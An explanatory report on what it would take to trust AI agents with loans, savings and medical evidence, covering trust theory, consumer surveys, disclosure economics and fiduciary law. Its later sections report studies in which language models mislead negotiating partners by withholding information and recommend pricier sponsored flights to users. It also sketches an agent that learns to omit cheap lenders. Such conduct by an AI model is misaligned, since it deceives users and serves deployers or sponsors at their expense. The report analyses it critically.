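# What It Would Take to Trust AI Agents with Financial and Medical Decisions

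## What trusting an agent means when money or health is at stake

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can act for someone, for instance by searching, filling in an application or paying a bill. Its user is the person it acts for, and its deployer is the organisation that offers it and sets its instructions, such as a bank, an insurer, a health service or a technology company. People have begun to ask agents which loan to take, which insurance to buy and for summaries of the medical literature on a treatment. Some also let the agent carry out the choice.

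In the opinion piece *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun writes that the personal agents on the market in late 2026 can buy products, send emails and make reservations. The piece's examples include Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet, SpaceX's Grok Bot, Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot. The four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) are preparing for wider use of such agents, according to the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026).

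Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice and that around £300bn sits in low-interest accounts. An agent that compared accounts honestly and moved the money would help many of those savers. But a saver sees only what the agent chose to show, so an honest comparison looks much like one that leaves out a better account.

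### Reliance, trust and warranted trust

In everyday speech, "trust" covers several things that can occur separately when an agent handles money or health. One is reliance, which is a behaviour. A user relies on an agent when she acts on what it tells her or lets its actions stand, whatever she believes about it. Trust itself is an attitude, which Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995) defined in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. By that definition, a person who has removed every way of being hurt may rely heavily on someone they hardly trust.

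Mayer and his co-authors also separated trust from the qualities that earn it, which they listed as ability, benevolence and integrity. Those qualities make up the trusted party's trustworthiness, and an agent can have or lack them regardless of whether anyone trusts it. It is doubtful that software can be benevolent, but a workable substitute is to ask whether the deployer's instructions to the agent put the user first.

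*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) argues that people who supervise automated machinery should calibrate their trust, matching it to what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, where people rely on a system beyond its competence. Too little leads to disuse, which also does harm (some of that £300bn may be an example). The paper adds that trust can be more or less specific. A user might sensibly trust an agent's arithmetic on a mortgage but distrust its choice of lenders, and a single overall feeling about "AI" would serve her badly on both.

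The philosopher Onora O'Neill has made a related point about public life, most prominently in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She thinks people should aim to trust only those who deserve it, rather than to trust more overall, and that doing so requires evidence they can assess. A campaign that raised confidence in all AI agents alike would fail her test.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) gives the most exact account of trust for this report's purposes. It treats trust in an AI as trust that the AI will keep a particular "contract", meaning some specified behaviour, such as ranking loans by total cost to the borrower. The AI is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can keep it, and a user's trust is warranted if it is caused by that trustworthiness. One could in principle test this by making the agent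 worse at keeping the contract, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the user's trust falls. If it doesn't, something other than trustworthiness was causing the trust.

Suppose a woman lets an agent move spare cash from her current account into savings. Her bank lets her reverse any transfer free of charge, she reads the log every Friday, and she would use the agent just as readily if she thought it mediocre. She relies on the agent but barely trusts it, because she has accepted almost no vulnerability. What trust she has is in the log and her right to reverse transfers. The arrangement is sensible, but she can only reverse what the agent has done. If it never mentioned a savings account that pays a percentage point more, the log contains nothing for her to reverse.

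Suppose a man asks an agent to find him a loan, trusts its answer because it is quick and fluent, and gets the lowest rate available to him. If the deployer ranks lenders by commission, he got that rate only because the cheapest lender happened to pay the highest commission that month. With different commissions, the agent would have recommended a more expensive loan just as fluently, and he would have taken it. His trust was unwarranted, although it turned out well. It would be unwarranted even if the agent really did look for the cheapest loan. The agent would then be trustworthy, but the man would still be trusting it for its speed and fluency, and he would go on trusting it if the deployer switched to ranking lenders by commission the next year.

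Users don't have to check an agent themselves for their trust to depend on whether it is trustworthy. An examiner can test the agent and publish a failure, and users can then leave. Most proposals for making agents fit for financial and medical decisions try to create this kind of link through disclosure of how the agent ranked and selected options, rights to inspect and test it, or institutions that pay compensation or impose penalties when it fails.

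### Why the user cannot simply wait and see

For many purchases, buyers learn from experience how much to trust the seller. A diner who has a bad meal at a restaurant does not return. Economists distinguish search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, from experience qualities, which the buyer discovers through use. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge at reasonable cost even afterwards. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same after the operation whether or not the appendix was diseased, so he never learns whether he needed the operation.

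Financial and medical advice is largely a credence good, meaning that people often cannot judge its quality even after following it. A borrower knows her monthly payment but not whether another lender would have offered her a lower one. A patient who took a drug and recovered cannot tell whether he would have recovered without it.

Feedback is also slow and noisy. A pension choice may take thirty years to show its result, and by then markets will have affected the balance more than the advice did. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so a single one is weak evidence of whether the agent decides well. Some errors cannot be corrected once they are discovered. Surgery often cannot be undone, and a person who gave up an insurance policy and then fell ill may find that no insurer will offer the old terms again.

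*Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the DRCF's report on consumers and AI, cites a survey in which 60% of consumers said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after one mistake. This offers little reassurance about financial agents, because users can only react to mistakes they notice. They would notice if an agent ordered the wrong shoes, but would have no occasion to notice that the pension it recommended was mediocre.

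Records from many users may reveal what one user cannot see. Someone who compared ten thousand of an agent's loan recommendations with the offers available to each borrower could measure how often the agent chose well, and for which borrowers it did not. This evidence is missing largely because of who has access to the records.

### From operator to observer

How much a user must take on trust depends on how much she delegates to the agent. Mills describes five roles for the human, adapted from work by Feng and colleagues (2025) on levels of autonomy for AI agents. Each name refers to the human's role, so a "consultant" is a person whom the AI consults. The roles and examples in the table below are Mills's, and the last column is based on the risks he associates with each role.

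| Human role | What the AI does | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on demand, e.g. summarises product terms | The summary is accurate and keeps the terms that matter |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the user, e.g. compares savings products as she refines the request | The products compared are a fair selection of those on offer |
| Consultant | Leads and asks for guidance, e.g. builds a switching plan and asks for preferences | The plan serves her, and the agent asked about the right things |
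| Approver | Acts, with her sign-off on key steps, e.g. prepares an application or transfer | The request shows what will really happen, and the unapproved steps are harmless |
| Observer | Acts continuously within set limits, e.g. executes approved actions and logs them | The limits hold, the log is complete, and someone will answer for a bad act |

When the user is an operator, Mills worries about accuracy and appropriate reliance. In the middle of the range, he also worries about over-reliance, users who don't challenge the agent enough, and influence that resembles advice. When the user is an approver, much depends on how well someone set the permissions and safeguards beforehand. An observer no longer makes each decision, so the hard problems are consent, accountability, auditability and redress. Mills does not expect every use to reach that stage, and he thinks few parts of financial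 services will become entirely autonomous.

The demands accumulate, so an observer needs a complete log as well as everything the collaborator needed, including a fair selection of products. Approval therefore protects less than it appears to. An approver sees one application, ready to sign, but not the eleven lenders the agent dropped, so signing it does not test whether the agent chose well.

Users may also move along the spectrum without deciding to. The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that helps people understand their household spending and, after an update, recommends credit products or facilitates applications. A user who had good reason to trust the spending summaries does not have comparable reason to trust the recommendations, but she might naturally trust them anyway because the product has the same name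 and style.

### What people say they trust

The fullest recent evidence on finance comes from Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, the survey behind Mills's review. The polling firm Yonder ran it online in April 2026 with 5,026 UK holders of a current, savings or similar everyday account, using quotas for age, gender, region and other traits. Mills writes in his executive summary that around 26% "trust" general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Yonder asked the narrower question of how far people feel that such tools "provide reliable financial information or advice", and 26% chose "completely" or "somewhat" reliable, nearly all of them "somewhat". Another 36% disagreed. Believing that a tool is fairly reliable is much weaker than being willing to be vulnerable to it.

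The other headline figure, that 1 in 5 UK adults are open to AI making decisions for them, refers to AI that acts within instructions or goals the user has set, not AI that chooses the goals itself. Yonder showed each respondent one of five imagined services in three versions, each more autonomous than the last. The share who said they would definitely or probably use the service was 36% for the version that only reviews accounts and makes recommendations, 30% for the version that acts but asks permission each time, and 20% for the version that acts on its own within the user's instructions or goals. 68% said they would not use that last version.

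Other surveys show the same drop between advice and action. Lewis Silkin's summary of the DRCF's report cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trust AI to compare prices and 11% trust it to place an order, but gives no sample size. GoCardless' *Black Friday*, a press release about a YouGov poll that the payments company commissioned, reports that 19% of consumers use an AI assistant to find the best deal and 13% of UK adults are likely to let one make a payment in the next year. In the United States, PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt* draws on 31,447 responses over thirteen monthly waves. Interest in letting AI manage money directly fell from 20% in autumn 2025 to 16% in summer 2026, while agents became far more capable.

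People are more afraid of letting an agent make a payment than of letting it compare products, though it is not clear that they should be. Users can spot a wrong payment on a statement, but they have no such record of a skewed comparison, which determines the payment they later approve. The Yonder results hint at the same mismatch. Lewis Silkin reports that consumers are more cautious about actions that cannot be undone, yet the least popular service in Yonder/FCA was moving money between one's own accounts, which is among the easiest financial transactions to reverse. The most popular was managing insurance, where a bad choice may stay hidden until the user makes a claim.

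Most people who use AI to shop for financial products say they check its advice rather than follow it blindly. Yonder asked the 630 survey respondents who had done so what they did next. Depending on the product, between 62% and 80% said they compared the AI's advice with other sources, and between 14% and 25% said they followed its suggestion. Checking elsewhere is one of the few ways a user can find an option that the agent left out. These figures are self-reported, though, and the habit may not last. Four in ten Americans who use generative AI to manage money told PYMNTS Intelligence that it had fully or mostly replaced their previous approach.

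Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* summarises a pair of experiments from 2021. Participants imagined a tumour that might spread or stay harmless, and chose between immediate surgery and a year's wait. In a parallel scenario, participants decided whether to shift an investment portfolio out of oil and gas. Everyone made an initial judgement, received advice from either an AI or a human expert, and could then revise their judgement. People moved further towards the human's advice in both scenarios, and the gap was wider in medicine. They responded to the AI about equally in the two settings, but responded more strongly to the human expert in medicine. Participants also reported more trust in medical than in financial professionals, so the wider gap seems to reflect faith in doctors more than any special suspicion of medical AI. The experiments are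 now useful mainly as history, because participants were reacting to a described system more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and people can now consult real ones.

These figures cannot show that anyone's trust is warranted, and the pattern of the answers gives some reason to think that much of it is not. In Yonder/FCA, 37% of people aged 25 to 34 rated the tools as reliable for financial information or advice, compared with 12% of those over 75. Among people who already use AI for their finances, 57% did. *Younger UK Consumers Reportedly Trust AI More Than Finfluencers And Media* (Faridi, 2026) reports separate FCA research in which 56% of investors and would-be investors aged 18 to 40 said that they trust AI tools. But ChatGPT is not more trustworthy because its user is younger. Experience may explain some of the difference, since regular users have seen more of what the tools can do,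 but it is weak evidence about qualities that do not show in use.

People do at least trust AI for some things more than others, as Lee and See would want. Of the respondents who had used AI, 75% trusted it to explain things clearly and only 23% trusted it to avoid giving misleading information. The more worrying group is the fifth or so of consumers who use AI at least monthly and trust it to admit ignorance or to avoid misleading them. They are the most willing to hand over decisions and the least likely to look for what the agent left out. In this group, 51% were likely to use an autonomous agent for their finances, compared with 21% of the regular users without that trust. The survey also found that 39% of the group wrongly believed they could complain through a formal route if a general-purpose tool's advice went wrong.

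## How a true answer misleads by leaving things out

Selective filtering means distorting a user's decision by choosing which options, facts or studies to show, even if everything shown is true. An agent asked to find a loan might list three real lenders with their correct rates and omit a fourth that would have charged less. The user would find no mistake even if she checked every line.

The candidate pool is everything the agent found, or could have considered, before it chose what to show. The selection rule is the criterion it used to keep, rank or drop items from that pool. "Lowest total cost first" and "highest commission first" are both selection rules. The user sees the result, but usually not the rule or the pool.

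### Lies, mistakes and summaries

Selective filtering, in which an agent leaves out relevant facts, is harder to catch than lying or fabrication because every item in the answer passes a fact-check. A liar asserts something he believes to be false, such as a wrong interest rate, and a diligent user can catch him by looking up the lender's rate. Language models also fabricate, for instance by citing a study that nobody ran, though it is debatable whether they believe anything when they do so. The user can catch this by searching for the study.

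The closest human equivalent is paltering, which Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues define in *Artful Paltering* (2017) as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. They contrast it with lying by omission, which is passively leaving out relevant information, and lying by commission, which is actively stating a falsehood. Across two pilot studies and six experiments, they found that paltering is common in negotiations. In Harvard's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Rogers writes that although the effect on the listener is the same, people who palter may feel less deceptive than liars do. The staff who configure an agent could easily feel that way about a filter that never produces a false sentence.

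Selective filtering is broader than paltering because nobody has to intend it. Suppose a deployer trains its agent to maximise completed loan applications, and the cheapest lenders have the longest forms. The agent may learn to omit those lenders even if nobody at the deployer wants or notices this. The borrower loses the same amount whether or not the omission was intended, so it makes sense to define selective filtering by its effect on her decision and consider intent only when assigning blame.

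An honest error can also distort a list, as when an agent misses the cheapest lender because the lender's website was down. A single answer rarely reveals whether the cause was an error like this or a bad selection rule. Over many cases, random failures will hide cheap and expensive lenders about equally often, while a bad rule skews the list in the same direction every time.

A good summary also leaves out nearly all of its source. The omissions do no harm if a user who had read and understood all the missing material would have made the same decision. An answer's length has little to do with whether it passes this test.

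Language models already mislead by omission when they bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), five models negotiated prices in pairs, and in some conditions only one side had the relevant private information. A judge model scored the informed side's honesty from 0 (an outright lie) to 4, with 2 as neutral, and the averages ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. The informed agents rarely lied outright, but they consistently made misleading claims or withheld information that would have helped the other side. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) used a model to classify messages from AI buyers in a simulated supply chain as truthful, deceptive or withholding. The buyers were truthful about what kind of buyer they were in only about half of their turns.

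An agent can properly withhold information from a counterparty. A tenant's agent, for example, should not tell the landlord how desperate the tenant is. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to disclose selectively on behalf of the person they represent. They may withhold only what that person is free to keep private, and they must always be truthful. The paper concedes that neither ethics nor law has settled where strategic ambiguity ends and deception begins. That uncertainty matters less between an agent and its own user, who came for help and did not agree to a negotiation.

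### Where the omissions happen

Consider a woman who wants to borrow £10,000. Before she types anything, the deployer has largely determined the candidate pool. It may have agreements with fifteen lenders in a market of forty, and then the other twenty-five cannot appear however well the agent works. (Medicine has its own version of this problem, publication bias, which can tilt the pool before any agent searches it.)

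The next step is retrieval, when the agent draws items from the pool. What it finds can depend on when it stops searching and how it words its queries. If it stops after five lenders have returned quotes, it misses the slower ones, which may be cheaper. A search for evidence that a drug works may well turn up different papers from a search for evidence on whether it works.

The agent then ranks what it has retrieved and usually shortens the list. If a borrower sees only three of five loans, the ranking determines which ones she can choose from, and a sponsor may have paid for one of the three places.

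Even a complete list of loans can mislead if it leaves out some of their terms. The agent might give each loan's interest rate and monthly payment but not the charge for repaying early. If the borrower expects to sell her car in a year and pay off the loan, that charge could determine which loan is cheapest.

Framing can make a true answer misleading. Suppose a borrower can take a £10,000 loan for three years at 7% or for five years at 9%, both with interest charged monthly. The payments are about £309 and £208 a month. An agent that describes the second loan only as "£101 a month cheaper" is correct, but it leaves out that the borrower would pay about £1,340 more in total.

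Omissions at the early stages are the hardest for her to discover. She can correct a bad framing by reading the loan's terms herself, and asking what else the agent found may undo a bad ranking. But neither step will reveal a lender that was never in the pool. The risk of losing the best loan also grows with each stage. If it has an 80% chance of getting through each of the first three stages, it reaches her only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), though someone reviewing any one stage might consider 80% good enough.

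### Five studies out of twenty

Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are twenty independent studies of a treatment. Each has a 0.7 probability of a favourable result if the treatment works and a 0.5 probability if it doesn't. Before seeing any evidence, a reader considers these two possibilities equally likely. Ten studies came out favourable and ten did not, but the agent reports only five, all favourable, and describes each accurately.

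The reader should multiply the odds that the treatment works by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the treatment works divided by its probability if it doesn't. Each favourable study multiplies this ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each unfavourable one by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Since the reader started at even odds, the probability that the treatment works is L/(1 + L), where L is the likelihood ratio.

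| What the reader knows or assumes | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| Five studies, taken for a random sample, all favourable | 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.38 | 84% |
| "The best five of twenty", all favourable | about 1.006 | about 50% |
| The full record, ten favourable and ten not | 1.4¹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.175 | 15% |

In the middle row, the agent always shows the best five studies, so it will show five favourable ones whenever at least five exist. With twenty studies, the probability of that is more than 99.99% if the treatment works and about 99.4% if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.006. The reader would almost certainly see five favourable studies either way, so she learns almost nothing from them about whether the treatment works.

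A reader who learns the selection rule therefore lowers her estimate from 84% to 50%. This is an improvement, because she no longer holds the false belief that the agent gave her, but it only returns her to her starting estimate. She would need the tally to reach the 15% that the full record supports.

The agent could have selected the same five studies from any record with between five and twenty favourable results. Given the full record, the probability that the treatment works would be about 0.3% with five favourable results, 84% with fourteen and 99.9% with twenty. The naive reader would put it at 84% in every case, so with fourteen she would be right, but only by luck, like the man whose agent ranked lenders by commission.

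The sentence "ten of the twenty studies were favourable" is shorter than five summaries, and in this model it contains everything the reader needs. Real studies differ in size and quality, so a tally alone would be too crude for an actual treatment decision. But the agent had room to describe the whole pool accurately, so a length limit would not excuse its choice.

### The argument that sceptical readers force the truth out

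Two economists argued in 1981 that this sort of concealment should fail against a rational audience. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose box could hold zero to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. He therefore states the exact number, since he gains nothing by being vague.

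CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains what economists call unravelling. The firm with the best news discloses it, so the audience infers that silent firms don't have the best news. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to disclose, and so on.

Milgrom (1981) proved a general version in *Good News and Bad News*. A salesman can report or conceal each piece of data about his product, but cannot misreport any of it. His commission rises with the amount the buyer purchases. Since he can always disclose everything, he will conceal something only if the buyer's estimate of quality ends up at least as high as it would have been after full disclosure. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average. If concealment never lowers her estimate, it can't raise it either, because her estimates would then be too high on average. So in equilibrium he hides nothing that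 would have changed her decision.

Unravelling would protect the reader in the example of the twenty studies. Suppose she knows that there are twenty and assumes that any study she isn't shown is unfavourable. If an agent showed her only five studies, all favourable, she would put the chance that the treatment works at about 0.3%. An agent that wants her to believe in the treatment would do better to show all ten favourable studies. She would then assume that the other ten were unfavourable and arrive at the correct estimate of 15%, without having seen any of them.

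So scepticism can in principle replace a disclosure law, which makes the theory worth taking seriously. But it depends on premises that Grossman and Milgrom state openly, and most of them hold less well for AI agents.

### Does the user know what the agent knows?

Buyers of the apples know that the seller has counted them. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not damage their firm's earnings. One of his answers is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information, so silence might mean ignorance. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) develops the same idea and finds that disclosure stays partial in equilibrium, because investors can't tell a manager who knows nothing from one with bad news.

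Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from zero to 100, and there is one chance in four that the seller hasn't counted them. A seller who has counted will now announce his number only if it is above about 33. If he says nothing, it is equally likely that he hasn't counted, in which case the box holds 50 apples on average, or that he has counted fewer than about 33, in which case it holds about 17 on average. Buyers pay for the average of the two, about 33 apples, so sellers with bad boxes profit because buyers can't tell them from sellers who haven't counted.

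More generally, if q is the chance that the seller hasn't counted, the cut-off is √q/(1 + √q) of the maximum. As q falls to zero, so does the cut-off, which brings back full unravelling, but the cut-off falls slowly. Even when there is only a one in a hundred chance that the seller hasn't counted, sellers with fewer than nine apples can keep quiet.

A user has reason to put the chance that an AI agent is ignorant of a relevant fact far above one in a hundred. The user doesn't know how many lenders or studies the agent looked at, and it may well have missed some. A deployer can also keep an inconvenient lender out of the pool, so that the agent never learns of it and has nothing to conceal. Milgrom recognized this problem in his own model and suggested treating the number of facts the salesman has as random and impossible for the buyer to verify, but he did not explore that version.

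### Do people draw the worst inference from silence?

Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more when the guess was high, and the receiver earned more when it was accurate. If unravelling held, receivers would treat silence as the lowest number, and senders would have no reason to hide any of the others.

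In practice, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld. Senders withheld numbers because they expected it to work, and their expectations of how receivers would respond were accurate on average.

The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback, which makes the result more worrying for finance and medicine. Laboratory subjects who learn the true number after every round can discover that silence is bad news, but borrowers don't get that feedback. A VoxEU column about this line of research concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". That seems sensible, though the twenty studies show how much a reader must know to interpret silence correctly.

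She might instead send her own agent to question the seller's, but current models do not seem very sceptical. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity whenever the other side had private information, on a scale where 2 is neutral. When neither side had private information, the OpenAI and Anthropic models scored below 2, so they were more suspicious when the other side had nothing to hide.

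### Can the user verify what she is shown?

Grossman assumes that anyone can check the seller's statements after the sale at no cost. He contrasts a doctor who states his medical school and the number of malpractice suits against him with one who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient could check only the first doctor's claims. An agent that gives a lender's name and rate, or links to a study, does reasonably well by this standard.

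Unravelling also requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom points out that his buyer can do this, which he says takes verification to "an extreme form". A user can confirm that the five studies exist and found what the agent reported, but to confirm that there were no others, she would have to repeat the search she delegated.

A deployer could make this kind of checking easier, for instance by publishing the pool along with the answer. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the unravelling argument to AI firms and argues that the market is unlikely to push them to do this. Where many similar products compete, a firm can win more use through flattery and signs of trustworthiness than through disclosures that users can check. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the survey finding that people trust AI much more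 to explain things clearly, which they can judge at once, than to avoid misleading them.

The theory also assumes that the sender knows what the audience wants to hear, and AI agents may fit this assumption better than most sellers do. CLS Blue Sky Blog's title suggests that a firm unsure of its audience's preferences may find silence safest. A personal agent that has read its user's bank statements and messages has less reason to be unsure, but the same knowledge would help a disloyal agent work out which facts to hide from the user.

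### The case for leaving things out

Agents need not show everything. People use them largely because they don't want to read forty loan agreements, and some information is useless without training that the user lacks. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who wants to explain his ulcer research to a patient, who might need four years of medical school to understand it. The information would help a patient choose between two doctors, but not enough to justify the years of study.

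Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows her as many of the most favourable facts as she can absorb, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If he has twenty studies with graded results and she can absorb five, the fifth-best result puts a ceiling on the other fifteen. But if each result is reported only as "favourable", her assumption rules out nothing about the others. Limited attention therefore helps a biased seller hide unfavourable facts, but it also makes a loyal agent useful.

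The best recent evidence that an agent could do this job comes from *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, September 2026). The paper presents a system that learns when to show a person extra information and when to withhold it. It defines the value of information in each case as the person's expected error without it minus her expected error with it. If the value is negative, showing the information makes her decision worse. The paper proves that when the number of disclosures is limited, the best policy is to disclose in the cases where this value is highest and never where it is negative.

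Nobody can observe one person deciding the same case both with and without the information, so the researchers estimated its value from the decisions of different people, some who had seen it and some who had not. In one task, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and the extra information was a machine-learning model's verdict. In the other, people sorted noisy images into sixteen categories, and the extra information was a short list of likely answers.

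For the emails, showing people the model's verdict every time lowered their accuracy from about 79% to 76%. The learned policy did best, at about 81%, when it could show the verdict in at most 30% of cases. With higher limits, it began to show verdicts that did harm, and accuracy fell to just below the level with no disclosure. For the images, showing the extra information every time raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%, and the learned policy peaked at about 86%. A simpler policy, which offered help on the cases where the model was least certain, did worse on the emails at every limit. It measured how hard a case was, not whether help would improve the decision.

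Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two user studies with 545 participants in total. Each participant classified twenty items and could receive extra information on at most six or at most fourteen of them. Some participants chose when to request it, and the learned policy selected the items for the others. On the images, participants with the learned policy were right 80% of the time, compared with 77% for those who chose for themselves. On the emails, the two groups did not differ significantly (82% and 83%).

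People may give less weight to advice they didn't ask for, which could explain the disappointing result. On the same emails, participants followed the model's verdict 96% of the time when they had requested it and 85% when the policy had supplied it. If participants in the policy group had always followed the verdicts shown to them, their accuracy would have been 85%. The researchers acknowledge that the studies were not designed to establish whether this caused the result.

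The paper solidly supports the claim that more information is not always better, so full disclosure is the wrong baseline for judging an agent. A list of forty loans might confuse a borrower more than a fair list of three, and it would be wrong to call the fair list a distortion just because she chose differently after seeing it. A better baseline is what she would choose if she understood all forty loans.

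But the experiments tested selection under easier conditions than a loan market would offer. Participants always saw the email or image itself, and the system chose only whether to show them all of the advice about it or none. The system also learned from cases with known right answers, which are scarce for pensions and for many treatments.

What the method shows people also depends on whose losses it is set to reduce. The researchers scored their policy by whether people answered correctly, but their proof works for any non-negative measure of loss. A deployer could instead use the commission it loses when a borrower picks the cheapest lender. The same method would then learn to show the borrower information only when doing so protected the commission.

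## Whose interests the agent serves

Two loan agents may search the market equally well, but one looks for the loan that costs the borrower least and the other for the loan that pays its deployer most. They differ in loyalty, the duty to put the user's interests before one's own and a third party's. For an agent, the competing interests are those of the deployer and any sponsor who pays the deployer.

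### Loyalty, competence and neutrality

An agent can be loyal but bad at its job. An agent instructed to put the borrower first may misread a table of fees and recommend the wrong loan without favouring anyone. More capable models make fewer such mistakes, but capability doesn't determine whose interests the agent serves. A disloyal agent does more harm as it gets better at predicting what the user will accept.

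Loyalty also differs from neutrality, which means treating the sellers even-handedly. An agent that listed lenders in random order would be neutral but of little use to a borrower. A loyal agent favours whichever lender suits the borrower. It might also tell her not to borrow at all, which an agent that is merely fair to lenders has no reason to do.

The law has long demanded loyalty from fiduciaries, people such as trustees and lawyers who must act for another person's benefit. American courts usually say that fiduciaries owe a duty of care, which requires reasonable skill and diligence, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to profit from their position or act under a conflict of interest without the other person's informed consent. English law separates the two duties more sharply. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1998), Lord Justice Millett held that a servant who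 loyally does his incompetent best has not breached a fiduciary duty, although he may be liable for negligence.

The duty of loyalty requires more than ordinary honesty. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him give it up anyway, because trustees who could keep such leases would have little reason to press for renewal on a child's behalf.

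A rule like this suits advice whose quality the user can't judge. A borrower would struggle to prove that a commission made her loan worse, but a court can establish whether the deployer took a commission.

### Can a company owe loyalty to its users?

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed extending fiduciary duties to online platforms in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Search engines and social networks collect a great deal of information about their users, who depend on these services and cannot see what they do with it. Balkin argued that users are in a similar position to a lawyer's clients, so platforms should owe them duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. He made the duties narrower than a lawyer's, since users of a free service expect it to make some money from their data. In an article for *The Atlantic* the same year, he and Jonathan Zittrain wrote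 that a mapping service, for example, should not send a driver past a pancake restaurant just because the chain paid it $20.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Many large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns its money from advertising, shareholders gain when it collects more data and holds users' attention longer, whether or not this is good for users. Khan and Pozen concluded that directors could not serve both groups. A duty to users would either give way to shareholders' interests or require a different business model, which Balkin had not called for. They also worried that calling platforms "fiduciaries" would flatter them and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as competition law.

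Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue shareholders' interests within the law. If a statute required companies to be loyal to users, directors would not betray shareholders by obeying it, just as they don't by obeying a pollution law. Asset managers already owe fiduciary duties to their clients even though they also have shareholders.

Balkin's reply shows that the law could impose such a duty, but it gives less reason to think that companies would honour it. A company that profits from disloyalty will read its duty narrowly and gain from every breach that nobody detects. Omitted lenders are hard to detect, so the duty would need to come with a way to find them.

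The fiduciary analogy fits AI agents better than it fits social networks. A user who asks an agent to find her a loan is asking for roughly what a human broker does, while few people think of a social network as acting for them. Software can't owe legal duties, so the deployer would have to owe them. Zac and Gal, who study AI shopping advice, write that proposals for fiduciary-like duties on AI intermediaries deserve serious consideration.

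### What models do when the deployer has sponsors

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 language models handle a conflict between a user's interests and a company's. Each model played a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned extra commission from some airlines. The system prompt, the deployer's standing instruction to the model, suggested favouring those airlines but did not require it. When a simulated user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

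The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user. They chose the sponsored airlines at random in each trial so that a model's bias toward a particular airline wouldn't affect the result. Details such as occupation implied whether the user was well off or disadvantaged.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Rewording the prompt in two other ways made no significant difference. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of the better-off users and 48.6% of the poorer ones. When models reasoned before answering, the rate rose by about 17 percentage points for better-off users and fell by about nine for poorer users, though that average fall was not statistically significant.

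In a follow-up, the prompt stated the user's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20%. The researchers then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − dearer price) / wealth + γ × commission in dollars

Here α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is its sensitivity to the user's loss, and γ is its sensitivity to the company's gain. If the sponsored ticket costs $300 more, the loss as a fraction of the user's money is −0.3 for a user with $1,000 and −0.0015 for one with $200,000. A model with a high β will therefore recommend the sponsored flight to the richer user but not to the poorer one.

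Most models strongly favored the sponsored flight, but less so for poorer users. They responded less consistently to the size of the commission, though models that nearly always chose the sponsored flight had little room to respond to a higher one. Most seemed to follow the hint about sponsors, less strictly when the cost to the user looked severe, rather than chase the largest payment. Sparing the people who would feel the loss most is humane, but it isn't loyalty, which would also forbid overcharging a rich user, just as a lawyer may not overcharge a rich client because she will hardly notice.

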